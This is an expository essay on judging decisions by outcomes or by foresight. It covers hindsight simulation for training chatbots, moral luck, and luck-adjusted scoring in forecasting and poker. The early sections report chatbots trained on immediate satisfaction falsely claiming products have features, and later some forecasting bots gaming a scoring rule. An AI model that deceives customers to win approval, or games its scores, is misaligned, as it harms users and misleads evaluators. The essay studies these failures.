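A *world model* here is a language model that predicts what will happen. The developers can keep the conversation out of its prompt so that the chatbot's claims can't affect its predictions.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying the right set is worth 1, buying the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely claims that one set is 8K, and the shopper, now 95% sure of it, buys the set. The foresight value, which is the payoff the shopper expects when buying, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so training on foresight rewards the lie. A world model that has the product facts gives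 the lie a hindsight value of −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer and also served as the main world model. Training had four steps:

1. The simulated customer asks the chatbots of two stores about three products each and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The world model supplies the consequence.
3. The customer, who has now seen both the conversations and the consequences, chooses the store with the better service.
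4. A training algorithm uses 10,000 of these choices to make the chatbot's answers more like the preferred ones.

The ordinary method skips the second step. Liang and colleagues measured *true utility* much as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase scores below 1 if a cheaper suitable product was available. With one chatbot and training algorithm, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training with simulated consequences lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the chatbot's own model, which is much smaller, simulated the consequences, true utility was still 0.12.

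They also prove that a long enough delay makes the evaluator's choices as close as one likes to those of someone who sees every later consequence. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less with each later step, the possible error in comparing two results is about 3.1 after 10 further steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a maximum total of 10. The proof covers only the error from stopping too early, not the error from a world model that predicts the wrong consequences.

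#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task, such as buying a television with 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on simulated consequences. Participants could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The *regret rate* is the share of buyers who returned it, which differs from regret in the sense of lost expected value.

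| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most important. Before people knew the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

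The study's 200 participants shared only ten shopping scenarios, though, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. In the January 2025 version of the paper, the hallucination rate across those scenarios was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0% for the other. The participants' reactions are good evidence of how people respond to false and true answers, but ten scenarios are much weaker evidence of how often each chatbot lies.

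### Bad luck or withheld facts

Most of the bad results in these experiments had little to do with luck, so they support the ex post score less than they seem to. The product details were fixed before the conversation began, and the chatbot could see them but the shopper could not. A chatbot that describes a 4K television as 8K has given bad advice, judged by the information it had. An evaluator with the product list could have caught the error before anyone bought anything.

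The experiments therefore show that it's dangerous to let a system's audience grade it when the audience knows only what the system told them. They don't show that the evaluator has to wait for the result, because Liang and colleagues compared immediate feedback only with two forms of hindsight, one of which revealed more than the other. Testing that would take another group of evaluators who saw the product list but no purchase. Nothing in the set-up suggests that this group would do worse.

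*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), supports this reading. They controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature a shopper wanted and counted how often it claimed the product had that feature. Training on immediate satisfaction raised the rate from 11.8% to 67.9% when the chatbot had information that the feature was absent, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information either way. Estimates of the chatbot's internal beliefs suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them.

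#### Features that the product list left out

The cases closest to a gamble in these experiments involve products with missing details. In one example, a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C are both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution is "not specified". The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said B was 8K, and the shopper bought it. The chatbot trained on simulated consequences recommended C.

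B could still have been the better bet if the probability *p* that it was 8K was high enough. Buying B is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, for an expected value of 2*p* − 1. Buying C is worth 1 if B isn't 8K, but only 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if B is, because the shopper then missed a cheaper suitable set. B has the higher expected value only if *p* is above about 87%. Even then, the chatbot should have told the shopper that B was a gamble.

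Liang and colleagues give utilities for products that meet the requirement and products that fail it, but no separate rule for products whose details are missing. But they call the claim that B is 8K false, which implies that buying such a product counts as a failure. If so, the score penalised the chatbot for claiming something it had no evidence for, regardless of how the gamble turned out, much as an ex ante score would. *Machine Bullshit* likewise counts any positive claim about an unknown feature as deceptive.

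#### An average over simulated results

The hindsight value is an expected value. The January version defined it by the rewards the user had received so far, which is close to a realized outcome. The June 2025 version uses the average under the world model's probabilities, which training approximates by drawing many simulated results. For shipment B, a good world model would produce a payment of 10 in a fifth of its simulations and nothing in the rest, so the average would be 2, which is B's ex ante score calculated from the world model's information instead of the trader's.

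Averaging gives this result only if evaluators report numbers. These experiments trained on comparisons, which can lead to a different ranking. Someone who compares one simulated result from each shipment will prefer A four times in five. A reward model fitted to those choices would rank A above B, unless evaluators were much less consistent about small differences than about large ones. Hindsight simulation could therefore bring back the preference for safe but inferior choices that comes from judging single results. The shopping tasks involve too little randomness to reveal this problem.

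Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since those errors don't depend on what it tells the user. That seems right, but the chatbot can still benefit from them. If the world model overrates a brand, recommending that brand will earn more reward than it should. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommendation system that learns from a simulator of users' reactions. The system earned more simulated reward over ten rounds than the alternatives, and its developers call the simulator a useful proxy and "not an oracle". A high score from the simulator that trained the system is weak evidence that real users would be happier.

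Simulated customers raise a similar problem. In each of ten scenarios, Liang and colleagues' simulated customer chose the same store as the majority of 30 people. Individual tastes are harder to predict. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models matched a particular evaluator's judgment of which answer was more helpful 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Giving the models examples of that evaluator's earlier choices raised the figure to only 51.0%. A simulated customer can probably judge whether a television has the required resolution, but it is much less reliable at predicting whether a particular person will enjoy a restaurant.

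Any score that records only what happened can also hide a better option. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated consequences said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The shopper bought the more expensive one and found that it met the requirement, so an evaluator who saw only that purchase had no reason to fault the chatbot.

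Real results avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive slowly. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests AI agents on replayed weeks of real events and gives them feedback as those events settle. In one version, the agent's memory gains a daily note on its past commitments, what happened afterward, and figures such as its number of false alarms. Another version starts three agents at once, follows whichever has done best so far, and drops weaker ones on days 2 and 7 to save money. Two days of results may be enough to spot an agent that is plainly failing, but, like the result of one shipment, they are a poor basis for choosing between two competent ones.

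## Moral luck: whether chance may alter blame

A bad result can be evidence that someone was careless. But people also seem to blame a person more after a bad result even when they already know exactly how careless that person was. Suppose two people drink the same amount at a party and drive home equally recklessly. A child steps in front of one car and dies, while nobody steps in front of the other. Most legal systems would punish the first driver far more severely, although the only difference between the two is where a child happened to be.

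Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck", expecting the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Thomas Nagel's reply, *Moral Luck*, became the standard account.

### Two drivers and the control principle

According to the *control principle*, people can be morally judged only for what depends on factors within their control, so two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in ways that neither could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a woman who steps on your toes because someone pushed her. Once you learn about the push, you stop blaming her. The principle also implies that the two drunk drivers are equally to blame, although people ordinarily blame one more than the other.

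Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. *Resultant luck* is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether a child is in a driver's path. Luck in circumstances affects which moral tests a person faces. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Luck in character affects what sort of person someone is, and luck in earlier causes raises the problem of free will. Only resultant luck comes between a decision and its result, so it is the kind that makes a decision's ex post score differ from its ex ante score.

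Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, people seem to judge blame by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A driver who was not at fault would then deserve no blame even if a child died, which matches what most people think. But the formula can't be quite right, because a drunk driver who harmed nobody would also deserve no blame, and Nagel agrees that this driver has committed an offence. Blame must also depend on the risk to others.

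Nagel makes a bolder claim about decisions under uncertainty. He denies that making a good enough decision, given what someone knew, puts them beyond blame however things turn out. If the American Revolution had failed and led to harsher repression, he argues, the attempt would still have been noble, but its leaders would have had reason to blame themselves for the suffering of other colonists. This directly challenges the ex ante score. Nagel accepts that people can also assess a decision by what its maker could have known, but he denies that this settles the moral judgment.

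Nagel also doesn't think such verdicts are just a mood that sets in after a disaster. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows while racing back upstairs, before seeing the result, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Even so, Nagel doesn't reject the control principle. He thinks it comes from the ordinary idea of moral judgment, but that applying it consistently would leave people almost nothing to judge.

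### Equal blame, unequal treatment

Enoch and Marmor argue in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that the unlucky driver has done something worse only in a sense unrelated to blame. An earthquake that kills many people is worse than one that kills a few, but nobody blames the earthquake. Defenders of moral luck have to show that the driver is more blameworthy, not merely that the event was worse.

A defender of moral luck might reply that people are responsible for what they do, and that only one driver killed someone. Enoch and Marmor answer that causing something isn't enough to make a person responsible for it. If the victim had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, the driver would have caused millions of people to go without it, but few would hold him morally responsible for their deaths. In their view, responsibility depends on what the driver could have foreseen from the information available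 when he chose to drive. Both drivers could foresee that someone might die, so they are equally to blame, while a careful, sober driver who hits a pedestrian is not to blame.

The AIDS example rules out blame only for results that nobody could foresee. The dispute is over whether someone deserves extra blame when a foreseeable death actually happens. To exclude that extra blame, Enoch and Marmor need the control principle, which they say they assume rather than defend in full.

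Zimmerman also denies that results affect how blameworthy someone is. He distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. The unlucky driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but he isn't responsible to a greater degree.

Enoch and Marmor argue that how blameworthy someone is and how others should treat them are separate questions, so it may not be wrong to punish one of two equally blameworthy drivers more than the other. Punishment also depends on deterrence, cost and what a court can find out, and an accident is some evidence of worse driving. The drivers' obligations can also differ, since the unlucky driver owes the child's family an apology and compensation, while the lucky driver has no victim.

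The point about evidence applies to real courts but not to the original case, where everyone knows the drivers were equally reckless. The obligation to the family remains even then, so it better explains why the two drivers' situations still feel different.

Enoch later added an argument from sport, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. People can judge how rational the choice was from the odds at the time, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that people can also set luck aside in moral judgment, and that they have reason to, because how well someone chose predicts their future behaviour better than how one choice turned out.

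### Punishment as a lottery

Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), doubts that the usual practical reasons justify harsher punishment for crimes that succeed. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort, but only Dee hits. Deterrence gives no reason to treat them differently, because neither makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence of a more determined attempt, but Lewis thinks it unjust to treat such unreliable evidence as conclusive, just as it would be unjust to lengthen sentences with age even if older criminals tended to be more determined.

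He finds a better rationale by turning one system of punishment into another, a step at a time:

1. Anyone who attempts murder draws straws for his life. If he exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and announces the result.
3. Criminals with a long straw serve a short prison sentence, so that nobody escapes punishment altogether.
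4. The official replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime. If the stand-in victim dies, so does the criminal.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal dies, and otherwise he serves the short sentence.

The last system is the familiar one, with death as the maximum penalty. Lewis sees no step that affects justice, so he concludes that the familiar practice is exactly as just as the lottery. Everyone who imposes the same risk receives the same punishment, a matching risk of the severe penalty. The victim's death shows that the criminal has lost the lottery, as a short straw would, and has no bearing on how guilty he is.

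That leaves the question of whether a lottery is just. Dee and Dum face the same odds, and people often accept a lottery as equal treatment when a burden can't be divided. But one of them dies and the other soon goes home. Lewis thinks the lottery's defenders have the stronger argument but that the practice is probably unjust anyway, and he admits he can't explain why.

The lottery spares courts from having to measure the risk, an advantage that matters well beyond murder. To fit the penalty to the danger directly, a court would need to know whether the victim's chance of dying was 80% or 40%. Punishing by results fits the penalty automatically, because a more dangerous act is more likely to bring the severe penalty.

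### The case for blaming the unlucky driver more

Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, holds that the driver who kills is more blameworthy than the one who doesn't. He argues from luck in circumstances, because opponents can answer the intuition that the first driver is worse with the intuition that the drivers are equal. Suppose two corrupt judges would each take a bribe, but only one is offered one. Many philosophers who think the drivers are equally to blame accept that the judge who took the bribe is more to blame. Hartman calls this combination of views the most popular response to moral luck, and he thinks it is unstable.

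The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Hartman's argument with three would-be murderers who have the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird gets in the way of the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman thinks luck makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target. Since Off-Target resembles Bulls-Eye about as closely as Sneezy resembles Off-Target, luck probably also makes Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

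The argument depends on its first comparison, and it isn't obvious that a sneeze makes anyone less guilty of a murder they were about to commit. The judges are a more convincing case of luck affecting blame, but one judge chose to take a bribe and the other never had to choose, whereas Off-Target and Bulls-Eye made the same choice. Luck that determines which choices someone makes seems different from luck that comes after the choice.

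An opponent who wants to treat all luck alike can follow Zimmerman, who thinks the judge who was never offered a bribe is just as blameworthy as the one who took it, because he would have taken it too. Hartman replies with the case of Charles, who has never been reckless but would gamble away his family's savings if he lost his job. On Zimmerman's view, Charles is already blameworthy, although he still has his job, finds such gambling repugnant and has no idea that he would do it. If his wife somehow knew and blamed him, he would be bewildered. Hartman seems right that blaming Charles makes little sense, but that is a problem for denying that luck in circumstances affects blame. Someone who denies only resultant luck can agree with Hartman about Charles.

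Michael Otsuka defends resultant luck without the analogy. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame entirely, but that the outcome of a wrongful risk can make the person who took it more or less blameworthy. The drunk driver could have taken a taxi, so he can't complain that he had no way to avoid being a killer. This explains why extra blame might not be unfair to him, but it doesn't show that he deserves it.

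Otsuka's view also gives little support to blaming people for good decisions that turn out badly. An adviser who recommends shipment B for good reasons takes no wrongful risk, so they deserve no blame when B earns nothing. Results would add to blame only when the decision was bad. Blaming the adviser would require Nagel's bolder claim about decisions under uncertainty.

### Taking a result to heart

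Susan Wolf's position lies between denial and acceptance of moral luck. She thinks other people should blame the two drivers equally because they are equally at fault, but the driver who killed the child should take the death to heart in a way that the lucky driver need not. Williams had already described a similar response, *agent-regret*. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own regrets it differently from a bystander, and may want to make amends. Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences. She compares it to generosity, because it involves giving more than justice requires.

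Michael Moore objects that if the unlucky driver is right to blame himself more, nobody has a good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Wolf can answer with the comparison to generosity, since a generous person gives more than anyone else could demand. Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. He argues that people judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, rather than just wanting him to feel worse. Psychologists can test this claim because it is about what people think.

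### What people say when they see both cases

*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) used two stories to test whether chance alters blame. In one, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone, and returns to find him either drowned or standing where she left him. In the other, a toymaker uses paint without testing it, although the supplier has a history of lead problems. Either three children die or the paint turns out to be safe. Some participants read one ending, and others read both and rated each person separately.

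The table gives the effect of the outcome on ratings by people who read only one ending, measured as the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings. For people who read both endings, it gives the share who rated the lucky and unlucky person identically.

| Judgment | Bath: effect with one ending (196 people) | Bath: identical ratings with both (95 people) | Paint: effect with one ending (254 people) | Paint: identical ratings with both (320 people) |
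|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong | 0.44 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
| How blameworthy | 0.39 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
| How much punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

People who saw one ending judged the unlucky person more harshly on all three questions. Most people who saw both endings judged the two people equally wrong and equally blameworthy, though a large minority still wanted to punish them differently. The results on blame therefore favour Wolf over Domsky.

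These results also differ from Fiery Cushman's 2008 finding that outcomes strongly affected blame and punishment but only marginally affected judgments of wrongness. In Kneer and Machery's experiments, outcomes affected blame much as they affected wrongness. Cushman pointed out to them that his questions used the word "blame" and theirs used "blameworthy", and they mention unpublished work suggesting that answers about "blame" depend more on the outcome. That fits Enoch and Marmor's distinction, since "blame" can mean either a reaction to someone or a judgment of what they deserve.

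To find out why the outcome affects people's judgments when they see only one ending, Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story and asked about the risk. Those who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was safe. They were also more likely to say that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on what she knew or believed. In the paint study, once the researchers controlled for perceived risk and negligence, the outcome no longer significantly affected judgments of wrongness or blame, though it still affected judgments of punishment.

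Kneer and Machery attribute the difference to *hindsight bias*, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Someone who reads both endings can see that the risk was the same and so rates the two mothers alike.

A gap of 12 percentage points isn't enough to prove a bias, though. Suppose a reader thinks the risk was equally likely to have been 30% or 70%. Learning that the child drowned should raise the reader's average estimate from 50% to 58%, and learning that he was safe should lower it to 42%. That is a 16-point gap, and the reader has made no mistake. Kneer and Machery acknowledge that an outcome can be evidence of the risk, but reply that negligence depends on the probability at the time of action. That is right, but readers who don't know that probability have to estimate it. A gap would have been much better evidence of bias if the story had stated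 the risk.

*They should have known better* also suggests that assumptions about negligence explain much of the effect. In one of its two experiments, 343 people judged a driver, and the researchers varied both how negligent she was and how bad the accident was. When the description of an accident doesn't say whether anyone was negligent, as in many earlier studies, people often assume that someone was and judge accordingly.

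Few people who compare two stories that differ only in outcome think that luck changes blame. Kneer and Machery conclude from this that resultant luck poses no real puzzle, which goes a little too far. Reading the stories together draws attention to the outcome and may push people to be consistent, and the majority could also be wrong. But defenders of moral luck can no longer assume that ordinary moral thinking supports their view.

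### Blame and repair after bad advice from an AI system

A developer who lowers an assistant's reward after a bad result doesn't have to claim that the assistant deserves it, because the reward is meant to change what the assistant does next. Developers could therefore train on either ex ante scores or results, whether or not they accept moral luck.

Lewis's worry about fairness mostly disappears in training. Rewarding shipment B by its result is also a lottery, and the average reward equals B's ex ante score. A penal lottery seems unjust because each criminal draws once and some lose everything. Training combines thousands of draws to adjust a single model, so no one bears the full loss from an unlucky draw. Rewarding results still has the practical advantage that the developer doesn't have to estimate the odds.

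Enoch's point about prediction applies more directly. Suppose two copies of the same model give two traders the same advice on the same evidence, and only one trader loses money. If the advisers were human, an evaluator might suspect that the unlucky one had taken less care. But the copies did the same thing, so the difference in results is no reason to trust one more than the other. If both failed to look for a port notice, the developer needs to fix the same fault in both.

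The company can still owe the two traders different things. It may owe the trader who lost money an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation, although whether the law requires payment depends on its rules about negligence and strict liability. The other trader has no loss to compensate.

Wolf's virtue seems to suit the company too, even when the advice was sound and the trader was unlucky. The company can express regret for the loss and offer to help without calling the recommendation a mistake. But retraining the assistant to avoid shipments like B would leave future traders worse off on average.

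## Scoring outcomes after removing luck: methods from forecasting and games

A developer has to decide how much of a trader's loss was bad luck before giving a luck-adjusted score to the advice that caused it. Forecasters and people who build poker programs have worked on this problem for decades because their results are noisy and they rarely have enough of them.

### How many results are enough

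The simplest remedy is to average. If results are independent, the average of n of them typically misses the true average by the standard deviation divided by √n, a quantity known as the *standard error*. Shipment B has a standard deviation of 4 and beats A by 1 on average. Statisticians commonly take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which here means 4/√n = 0.5, or 64 shipments. The general rule is:

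number of trials = (2 × standard deviation / gap)²

With 64 shipments, the measured average for B falls below 2 about as often as above it, so an evaluator who didn't know the odds would see a gap of at least two standard errors only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing one, the evaluator would need roughly 130 shipments.

Independence between outcomes also matters. If a hundred shipments go through the same port in the same week and the port closes, they all fail, and the evaluator learns little more than from a single shipment.

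The formula squares the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation cuts the number of trials needed to a quarter. An evaluator who can't get more results can therefore gain a lot by making each one less noisy.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

An assistant's advice often rests on a probability, which an evaluator can score once the event has happened or failed to happen. The obvious scoring rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a website where people and AI systems forecast real events, demonstrates this with a fair die. Someone who gives a six its true chance of about 17% averages 0.72 points, but someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

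Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it disappears only when q equals p. Here are two forecasts of an event whose true chance is 0.7:

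| Forecast | Score if the event happens (70%) | Score if it doesn't (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecast scores worse on average, but it scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The difference between the two scores averages 0.04 and has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an evaluator needs about 84 such questions to separate the forecasters by two standard errors.

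A proper scoring rule uses only the forecasts and the results, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the true chance of each event. With enough questions, it still ranks forecasters as someone who knew those chances would, which makes it an attractive ex post score.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual result. This rule is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. In the example above, the logarithmic rule would separate the two forecasters after about 65 questions.

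A more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision. Buying shipment B makes sense whenever its chance of paying 10 is above 10%. The true chance is 20%, so an assistant that says 50% has an expected penalty of 0.09 but still recommends the right shipment, while one that says 8% has an expected penalty of only about 0.014 but recommends the wrong one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), notes that M6, a large forecasting competition, also showed the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

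### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts. The evaluator puts questions with the same forecast into a group and compares how often the events in each group happened:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened.
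- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency.

The averages weight each group by its number of questions. Suppose an assistant forecasts whether each of 100 ships will arrive late. It says 0.9 for 50 ships, of which 35 are late, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are late. Overall, 40% are late, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecasts of 0.9 were too high by 0.2 and the forecasts of 0.1 matched the observed frequency, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Each group's late rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17.

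Only the uncertainty doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill. It would be 0.25 if half of all ships were late and under 0.05 if 5% were, so differences between Brier scores from different sets of questions may mostly reflect the questions. Improving the resolution requires knowing more about ships, but the calibration error is easy to fix. A trader who learned to read the assistant's 0.9 as 0.7 would lower the score to 0.15.

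Splitting the Brier score this way doesn't remove the luck from it. Among 50 ships that each have a 70% chance of being late, the share that arrive late will typically differ from 70% by 6 or 7 percentage points, so even perfect forecasts will seem slightly miscalibrated. If every forecast is a different number, each question forms its own group, and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score.

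### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

If the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.9 answer different questions, all about events with a 70% chance, one of them may by luck get more events that occur. An evaluator would then need about 420 questions from each forecaster to tell them apart. If they answer the same questions, they share that luck, so most of it cancels in the comparison and 84 questions are enough.

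Metaculus applies this idea in its *peer score*, the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. On a hard question everyone's logarithmic score is low, but the peer scores still add up to zero.

Metaculus applies the same principle in its regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it tested 173 forecasting bots on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus chose at random apart from some scheduling constraints. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

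Metaculus then compared the combined forecasts of the ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, because choosing them by their scores on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on the questions used for the comparison. It also ranked bots by total score instead of average score. Two bots with top-five averages finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. A high average is much easier to get by luck on 51 questions than on 297.

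For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual result / professional team's probability for it)

The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 means they typically gave the actual result about 1.2% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49.4% instead of 50%. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. At that spread, Metaculus would need roughly 840 shared questions for a gap of 1.25 to reach two standard errors.

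The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Counting wins would have made the contest look lopsided, just as it favours the forecaster who says 0.9 in the example above. Metaculus also rightly warns that a gap too small to detect isn't a tie, since the interval still includes a fairly clear professional lead.

The next season was even closer, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the teams were equal, chance would give one side or the other a lead at least that large about 93% of the time. If the spread were the same as in the spring contest, confirming such a small lead would take nearly 20,000 questions. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance too.

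The bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus points out that their true level could have been about −15 throughout, so luck could explain why they seemed to be falling behind. Luck can't explain the jump to −1.25 in spring 2026, because the confidence interval for that score is well above the interval for the −20.0, which ran from −28.6 to −11.4.

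Rankings of individuals are less reliable than the team comparison, because having more competitors raises the chance that luck puts someone in the wrong place. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer only four did. The top ten bots in spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but the confidence interval for each was about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus couldn't tell which was best.

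Adding questions would reduce the luck in these scores but wouldn't fix their other faults. Some bot makers found they could raise their scores on questions with whole-number answers, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, by putting all their probability on whole numbers. Human forecasters had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same, so Metaculus changed how it scored those questions. Xu and colleagues describe a more serious fault. A model may have already seen the result in its training data or in a search, in which case its score measures what it has read.

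### Scoring forecasts before the event

When a result would arrive too late to be useful, evaluators can use *proxy scoring*, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017. It scores each forecast against a stand-in for the result, such as the average of other people's forecasts. If the stand-in is right on average and a forecaster can't influence it, honest forecasts still get the best expected score.

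Return to the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9, and let c be the group's forecast. The squared error of the 0.9 forecast minus that of the 0.7 forecast is:

(0.9 − c)² − (0.7 − c)² = 0.32 − 0.4c

If c averages the true 0.7, the average gap is still 0.04. But c might typically differ from 0.7 by only 0.1, whereas the real result is always 0 or 1. The standard deviation of the gap then falls from 0.18 to 0.04, and the evaluator needs 4 questions instead of 84.

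Proxy scoring can identify the better forecaster with fewer questions only if the group is right on average. If the group's forecasts average 0.85, the overconfident forecaster will score better, and extra questions will only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer. Proxy scoring also penalises a forecaster who knows something the group doesn't, such as that a port has closed.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks people to predict the forecasts of another group of skilled forecasters and rewards them for coming close. It suits questions about the distant future or about what a policy would have done if it had been adopted. It should encourage accuracy if the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the right answer. But if each group expects the other to make a common mistake, both have a reason to repeat it.

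Neither method uses the real result, so both give a kind of ex ante score, with the group's beliefs used in place of the true odds. An evaluator can later check whether the group was right on the questions that resolve. Developers can also train forecasting models on market prices instead of results, for much the same reason.

### Subtracting known chances

Sometimes the evaluator knows how some of the chance events turned out. Suppose shipment B pays 10 only if the weather is clear (a 40% chance) and a buyer turns up (a 50% chance), so it still pays one time in five. The evaluator knows the odds for the weather but not for the buyer, and guesses before any ship sails that B is worth 6 in clear weather and 0 in a storm.

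On that guess, B is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 before anyone knows the weather. Clear weather is therefore good luck worth 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, and a storm is bad luck worth 2.4. The evaluator subtracts the luck from the result:

| What happens | Chance | Result | Luck in the weather | Luck-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, buyer | 20% | 10 | +3.6 | 6.4 |
| Clear weather, no buyer | 20% | 0 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
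| Storm | 60% | 0 | −2.4 | 2.4 |

The adjusted scores still average 2, but their variance is about 10 instead of 16, so about 41 shipments now give the same precision as 64 did without the adjustment. The guess was wrong, since B is really worth 5 in clear weather, but the luck in the weather averages zero whatever the guess is, so subtracting it doesn't change the long-run average. A very bad guess would make the scores noisier. If the evaluator had guessed 20, the variance would have been 64, and 256 shipments would have been necessary.

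Statisticians call this method *control variates*. In general, the evaluator takes the result v and some other quantity w whose true average ω is known, and calculates:

adjusted result = v − c × (w − ω)

The best choice of the constant c leaves a share of the variance equal to 1 minus the square of the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%.

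### AIVAT in one hand of poker

Poker suits this method because everyone knows the odds of each card. An earlier tool, MIVAT, corrects only for the cards. But good players also sometimes act at random, for example by bluffing with only some of their weak hands, and a bluff may happen to come when the opponent has a weak hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) also removes that luck for any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. That player is usually the poker program, since its developers can look up how often it would have made each choice.

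Their formula is:

luck-adjusted score = base value + the sum of the corrections

The base value averages the payoff over all the private cards the program could have held, with more weight on cards that would more often have led it to play the same way. There is one correction for each choice with known odds, whether the dealer or the program made it:

correction = average estimated value before the choice − estimated value after it

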